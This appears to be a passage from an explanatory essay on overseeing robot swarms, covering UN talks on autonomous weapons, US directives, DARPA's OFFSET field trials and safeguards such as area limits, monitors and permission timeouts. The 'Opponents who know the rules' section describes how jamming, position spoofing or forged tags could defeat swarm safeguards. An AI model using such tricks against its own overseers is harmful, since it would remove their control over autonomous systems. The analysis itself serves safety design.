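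A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, allows the use of these weapons only in accordance with the laws of war and refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An earlier 2025 version, which Wood quotes, would require a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. That wording could support much of what Devitt proposes, since simulations and a written directive are ways of predicting and explaining effects. It could also exclude a swarm whose group behaviour nobody can adequately predict. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, welcomed a paragraph on understanding a system's effects in its context of use and called such understanding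 a key component of meaningful human control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a UN (2026) transcript, without settling whether an agreement would be binding. They interpreted the report differently, and Turkey stated for the record, in another UN transcript, that its references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under Turkey's interpretation, limits set in advance could be enough for at least part of a mission.

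The Red Cross recommended firmer rules in its working paper for the experts' last session, which ICRC (2026) summarises. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The second rule would limit the targets before use, and much more tightly than leaving each commander to define them.

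The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the mandate uses the word "developing" because some delegations objected to "negotiating". The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. There is still no specific international rule on whether a directive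 written in advance counts as sufficient control, although the existing laws of war apply to any weapon a directive authorises.

The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. As Wood quotes it, weapons must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on their status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Advance guidance could help with understanding and procedures, but feedback needs a working connection.

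That wording may not last. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In April, the military had already revised its guidance on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future war may require completely autonomous ones. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

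The United States is also changing how long approvals last and what cancels them, at least for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as that of using the equipment. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

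Time-limited approvals would suit swarms well, but the rule on repeated reviews would suit them only if "material change" included changes in the group. Going from ten robots to forty changes no components or code, yet it can stop a swarm from working because the robots spend most of their time avoiding each other.

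## Field trials, and conditions that were not rehearsed

Most swarms described so far ran only in simulation or in a laboratory. OFFSET, the US programme whose tactics the RISE control system uses, is probably the fullest outdoor test of tactics prepared in advance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched it in 2017. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each had to build a swarm of about 250 small aircraft and ground robots that one person could direct through a town.

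### Two swarms in a mock town

The final field experiment was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a training site about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which describes Northrop Grumman's swarm, the organisers put up 1,901 printed tags to represent things such as civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and high-value targets. Some tags had a short-range radio that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to give up its task until a "medic" revived it.

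| | CCAST (Raytheon BBN) | RISE (Northrop Grumman) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots available | 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots | 177 aircraft, 97 ground robots |
| Largest mission | 140 real robots and 50 simulated ones, of which 110 set out | 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots in use at once |
| Who gave the commands | One person in a virtual-reality headset (two in the largest mission) | One operator at a laptop, directed by a commander |
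| Radio link | Through a central base station | From robot to robot |

The simulated robots appeared on the commander's display beside the real ones and took the same orders. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two swarms operated jointly with a total of more than 300 platforms.

How many robots one person controlled depends on how they are counted. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In one of its main examples, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them simulated, but that is the total over two hours, not the number in motion at once. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports 130 physical and 30 simulated drones under one Raytheon operator. Adams and colleagues list 81 to 93 real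 vehicles for the main days with a single commander, and 140 for a mission with two.

Northrop Grumman's single operator also had help from a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field officer, and eight or nine people who placed, repaired and watched the robots.

Neither swarm relied mainly on emergent coordination. In CCAST, a central program turned the commander's orders into instructions and usually chose the robots, which then planned their own paths. RISE's designers say "multi-robot system" is the more accurate term for their swarm. OFFSET is therefore good evidence about prepared tactics but much weaker evidence about swarms in which robots only react to their neighbours.

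### Preparing the missions

Raytheon's team wrote each mission as a tree of tactics. Some tactics began at once, some began when others finished, and some waited for a signal from the commander. The headset displayed this signal as a red button with a raised cover. In a typical plan, the robots first scanned the buildings. The commander then started a second phase to search the places that looked promising, and a third to secure the target. The team could run a plan in its simulator and refine it before the mission.

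The team also used the simulator to study crowding in the launch area. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team kept the robots 5 metres apart on the ground. An aircraft whose path is blocked has to hover while it looks for another route, and its battery lasts only 10 to 20 minutes. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, simulated 800 missions at Fort Campbell before the experiment. They tested five plans that sent the aircraft out in one to six waves, with four distances between parked aircraft and two parking patterns, and ran each combination 20 times.

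Parking the aircraft 2 metres apart produced the fewest blockages, but they lasted much longer. An aircraft stuck for ten minutes counts as one blockage, while one that pauses for five seconds in six places counts as six. When Brown and Adams added up the time aircraft spent blocked in their 800 simulations, 4 or 5 metres was clearly better than 2, the spacing they would have chosen from the number of blockages alone.

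Northrop Grumman's team had about an hour before each mission to place the robots and agree on a plan. One plan began with three fixed-wing aircraft scanning the site. A minute later, quadcopters started three more scans, and a minute after that, ground robots set off north along routes the operator had drawn. The operator needed only nine tactics and 14 marks sketched on the map to start all of this.

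### What the commanders changed

Adams told Oregon State University that the commander is like a quarterback in American football, who chooses a play and makes minor adjustments. In practice, the adjustments could take up most of a mission.

On 16 November, Raytheon's team planned to launch all 91 of its real robots at once in front of official visitors. The commander started the plan at 10:00, and many robots blocked each other, as they usually did after a large launch. Normally the commander would have waited for the blockages to clear, but with the visitors there, the commander gave new orders early to get the swarm moving. Waiting is sometimes the better choice with a swarm, but it is hard to do in front of an audience, and a simulation of the robots does not include that pressure on the commander.

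In the first 35 minutes, 74 of the 91 robots set out, many of them more than once. The other 17 did not necessarily fail, because a robot may also stay put when it is blocked or has no task. The mock hostile devices neutralised many of the robots that did set out. Northrop Grumman's team reports occasional collisions with the surroundings, but it repaired robots on site and could use more of them with each mission. These numbers do not give a reliable failure rate, which an overseer would need to compare the trial with the simulations.

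RISE's ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the swarm spent most of its time on the first of the scenario's four phases, spreading out and gathering information. The team used 13 tactics over the whole event and says it would have needed more if the robots had been more capable. The trial therefore tested scanning much more thoroughly than raids or other tasks that require robots to work closely together.

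### When the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the Raytheon commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise in the room. About 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181, from 12 missions) were in the range they classify as overload.

The overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. On 16 November, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload while the visitors watched, and 5 per cent did after they left. The longest spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders that the system did not carry out. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than a hundred simulated robots at work and the estimates stayed mostly normal. The number of robots evidently affected overload less than whether the system was working.

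The study covers only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. They could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a typical value for visual workload, which cannot show when the commanders had too much to look at. Stress, however, raises the heart rate and probably made some of the workload estimates too high.

One commander felt "red lined" when they could no longer trust the software to choose the robots. In an early mission that mixed real and simulated aircraft, the allocation program assigned both because nobody had written a rule to separate them. The commander, who was supposed to be supervising, had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area.

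### Trials and announcements in 2026

In September 2026, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft. Saab's BlueBear and a group of companies led by Applied Intuition supplied competing systems. The announcement says that the Army needs to understand how to use swarms "effectively, safely and at scale", and that more trials will follow in 2026 and 2027. It gives no decision rules and does not mention simulation or who may stop the aircraft. Eight aircraft are few enough for a person to watch individually, at least for a short time.

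In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was going ahead with a larger project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the software comes out of a competition worth up to $100 million, in which companies must pass increasingly complex rounds. Evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

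A general who led one of the organisations behind the competition wants commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. Operators are supposed to clearly understand what the system is doing and why, but that is a goal and not a test result. If a commander speaks the limits aloud during a mission, nobody will have simulated that exact wording beforehand. The software could run a quick simulation and show the result before acting, though this would take some of the time that plain language was meant to save.

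According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the competition's later phases include finding and engaging targets. Several defence officials want generative AI only to translate commands, not to control how the drones behave. This would help overseers because engineers could test the drones' tactics separately from the language model, although a mistranslated order could still start the wrong tactic.

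Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy To LUCAS* reports plans for a demonstration in autumn 2026 in which one operator would control a swarm of attack drones. Such a demonstration can show that the drones cooperate, but an overseer would also want to know how they respond to problems the organisers did not plan.

### Losing contact

On 17 November 2021, gusts at Fort Campbell reached 28 miles an hour, stronger than any in which Raytheon's team had flown. After an hour and a half of network trouble, the commander started a plan with 81 real and 30 simulated robots at 13:31, but the display was not receiving the robots' positions. Almost immediately, aircraft of the oldest type began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not issue orders until the display was working again, and began calling the aircraft back at 13:37. The aircraft had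 such short battery lives that these six minutes were between 30 and 60 per cent of a flight.

Testers can prepare for lost contact by cutting the radio link at different times and places, for one robot or for all of them, and measuring how far the robots travel and whether they collide on the way home. But a test that only switches off the robots' radios would not have produced that day's fault, in which the robots had received their orders and set off but the commander could not see them.

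The two companies' networks also failed in different ways. Raytheon's robots needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so they lost contact behind buildings and trees. Northrop Grumman's team had found large dead zones with ordinary Wi-Fi and switched to a network in which robots relay messages. Its standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots on the new network, so the team had to replace that software. A simulation of ten robots in which every message arrives would not have revealed these problems.

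### Robots that drop out

Testers can remove robots at random and see whether the others fill the gaps. Raytheon's tactic for scanning a building needs four aircraft with forward-facing cameras, one for each side, and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. If each aircraft has an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing, the chance of a complete scan is only 59 per cent. Adding one spare of each kind raises it to 91 per cent. An engineer can calculate these figures and confirm them in simulation.

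But real robots often fail together. The aircraft that fell on 17 November were all 3DR Solos, which made up 40 of the team's fleet of 139. The team suspects that the wind tilted them beyond a limit in their settings and that they then stopped correcting their position. A spare aircraft doesn't help if it has the same weakness. Testers can simulate the loss of every aircraft of one type, and probably should, but they have to guess which other features the robots might share, such as a batch of batteries or a software update.

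RISE's designers also describe how, when robots cannot finish their tasks, other robots have to take over or the commander has to reconsider the plan. If the task is impossible, for example because a doorway is too narrow, each replacement fails in turn. A rule that abandons a task after three failures would prevent this, but it might abandon a task that a fourth robot could have done.

### Surroundings that have changed

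The Northrop Grumman team's map left out some trees. The operator noticed and drew no-go zones around them by hand. This worked because somebody could compare the map with the site before the robots set off, which is harder in a smoke-filled warehouse.

Small changes to a mission can also change which launch plan works best in simulation. At another site, Brown and Adams simulated launches of the same aircraft to two lists of buildings that they considered broadly similar. For one list, sending the aircraft out in two waves reduced the total time they spent blocked, and adding more waves increased it again. For the other, this time kept falling up to three waves and then levelled off. Anyone writing guidance on the number of waves would therefore have to specify the destinations too, or advise people to simulate each new list.

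Testers can vary only the surroundings they have included in the simulator, such as wind, doors and the position of obstacles. The commander's equipment is part of the surroundings too. Raytheon's team discovered at an earlier exercise that the hand controllers responded badly in the cold, so at Fort Campbell the commanders kept them warm inside their clothes.

### Opponents who know the rules

A swarm's failure rate in random simulations may not predict its failure rate against an opponent. Suppose a swarm fails in one in 1,000 random simulations, always because of a particular pattern of radio interference. If an opponent can produce that pattern in half of all missions, the swarm will fail in about half of them. More random simulations would not reveal this risk, but a deliberate search for failures might.

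OFFSET's mock opponents followed fixed rules, which the organisers occasionally revised, whereas a human opponent could have learned from each mission. Even so, the mock opponents neutralised so many of Raytheon's robots close to the start that the team had to change its procedure. Neutralised aircraft flew home by themselves, and once most had landed, a person with a transmitter walked through the launch area to revive them.

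An opponent can exploit safeguards just like any other rule the robots follow. If robots return home when they lose contact, a jammer can clear an area of them without damaging any. Anyone who follows the returning aircraft will also find the launch area and the people working there. If the robots instead carry on without contact, the opponent can use jamming to remove the operator's influence over them.

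People may try to trick civilian swarms too. If engineers used printed tags to keep the robots away from the cloakroom's fire exit, a prankster could print tags that keep them away from the deposit area. Engineers can invite people to trick the swarm before its first use and fix the weaknesses they find. These tests cover only the tricks that the testers think of, and publishing the swarm's rules for overseers could help others think of more.

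### Meeting another swarm

Four days before the end of the Fort Campbell tests, the organisers announced that both companies' swarms would operate at the same time. In the largest joint mission, Raytheon placed 140 real robots in its launch area and Northrop Grumman had 181. The teams did not communicate directly. The organisers gave each team half of the site, and Raytheon's commanders could see the other swarm's positions but not its tasks.

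The two swarms therefore operated in the same town but did not have to use the same streets. Adams and colleagues expect that mixing them would have increased the commanders' workload, because the commanders would have had to tell the two sets of robots apart. Raytheon used two commanders at once for the first time on this mission, and the log did not record which of them had issued each order. An investigator trying to find out who was responsible for a collision would have had to rely on video and people's memories.

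Testers can simulate two swarms together if they have both programs. Two fire services could do this for their search aircraft and agree, for instance, that all aircraft dodge to the right. But companies may not want to share their programs, and a hostile force will not. Even two harmless swarms could keep pushing each other off course if each treats the other as a moving obstacle. Assigning the swarms to separate areas removes most of this risk, as long as every robot knows where it is and somebody has the authority to set the boundary.

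### Safeguards on board

When a prediction fails, the swarm still has its limits. A robot can enforce an area limit by itself if it compares its position with a stored boundary and turns back in time. It has to start turning well inside the boundary:

margin = position error + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

With a position error of 5 metres, a speed of 8 metres a second, half a second to react and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the margin is 5 + 4 + 8 = 17 metres. On a round site 305 metres across, this puts about a fifth of the ground out of use. False position signals can defeat an area limit completely, but a time limit is harder to defeat because it needs only a clock. Raytheon's aircraft also had a battery limit and flew home when the charge ran low.

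A monitor can compare conditions during the mission with those in the tests. For example, it might keep the aircraft on the ground when the wind is stronger than any the team has flown them in. Monitors can miss untested combinations, because the wind and the number of aircraft may each be within the tested range although nobody has tested that wind with that many aircraft. They also raise false alarms. If each of thirty aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a mission, there will be at least one in 26 per cent of missions. Recalling the swarm only when at least three aircraft raise the alarm cuts false recalls to 0.3 per cent of missions, but the swarm then keeps flying when only two have detected a real danger.

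Once a monitor has raised the alarm, the robots need something to do, and every choice suits some failures better than others.

| What the robots do | When it works | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or stand still | The problem is brief and the surroundings are calm | Batteries run down, or robots block an exit |
| Land where they are | The ground below is clear | People, water or traffic are underneath |
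| Return to the start | Robots know where they are and have enough charge | Positions are false, or all the robots return at once |
| Finish the task, then return | Stopping halfway is more dangerous than finishing | The task itself is the problem |

Returning is a common choice, but a mass return is itself a group behaviour. Brown and Adams found a second peak of congestion between 14 and 19 minutes into their simulated missions, as aircraft came back to the launch area. If an area can receive one aircraft every five seconds, eighty aircraft need almost seven minutes to land. Brown and Adams decided against a waiting zone in the air because the aircraft would have had to keep more charge in reserve and spend less time on their tasks.

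The last safeguard is to ask a person again. With Raytheon's red buttons, the swarm did not move from searching to securing a target until the commander released the next part of the plan. This check depends on what the commander can see. On 17 November, the commander started the plan while the display was receiving no positions. Software could refuse an authorisation until the display is up to date. It could also make each authorisation expire, so that an old approval does not still apply after the situation has changed.

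### Whether a swarm can be called off

People disagree about whether anyone can reliably call off a decentralised swarm. The Red Cross wants supervisors to be able to deactivate autonomous weapons in time. Sceptics can object that there is no central computer to switch off and that some robots may be out of reach when the order goes out. Supporters of networks like RISE's can answer that the robots pass messages on, so each needs only one neighbour within range. RISE's designers point out that with a central base station, two robots side by side cannot exchange messages unless both are connected to the station.

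Repeating the order helps a great deal if robots miss messages at random. Suppose each of a hundred robots has a 90 per cent chance of receiving any one broadcast. The chance that all of them receive the first is about one in 38,000. After five broadcasts, the chance that every robot has received at least one is 99.9 per cent. But a thick wall will block every broadcast to a robot behind it, so repetition will not help that robot unless another robot can reach it.

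The order also has to leave the commander's computer, which is where the delay on 17 November began. That swarm had a central controller, so central control does not guarantee a quick recall either. RISE's designers acknowledge that if their central tactics program fails, nobody can command the swarm. They plan to run the program on the robots instead, which would remove the single point of failure, but a recall would have to reach more copies of it.

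Recalling a swarm is also harder when its robots can replace each other, as Raytheon's aircraft can do automatically when one runs low on charge. If a recall reached only some of the aircraft in such a swarm, the rest might treat the departing ones as losses and take over their work. The recall order should therefore cancel the task as well as call back the robot.

A more dependable method is for the control station to send permission to continue at regular intervals, and for each robot to turn back if it has not received that permission for a set time. The table gives an invented example in which a hundred aircraft fly a 20-minute mission at 10 metres a second. The station sends permission every 10 seconds, and each aircraft misses 5 per cent of the messages at random.

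| Aircraft turn back after | Distance they could fly first | Aircraft that turn back needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds without permission | 100 metres | Nearly all |
| 20 seconds | 200 metres | About 25 |
| 30 seconds | 300 metres | 1 or 2 |
| 60 seconds | 600 metres | Practically none |

A thirty-second limit looks like a good compromise, although an aircraft could cross the whole site at Fort Campbell in that time. Buildings block many messages in a row, so the real number of needless returns would be higher. A longer limit would let the swarm keep working for longer without contact, but calling it off would take correspondingly longer.

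Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because they have different promises in mind. Engineers can credibly promise that a swarm will be heading home by a set time, even if nobody can contact it, since each robot needs only a working clock and enough charge. They cannot promise that it will stop as soon as somebody orders it to. A guaranteed return time is probably enough for a warehouse search. But an armed swarm might carry out all of its attacks in the minutes before its permission runs out, so a time limit alone might not protect the people under it.
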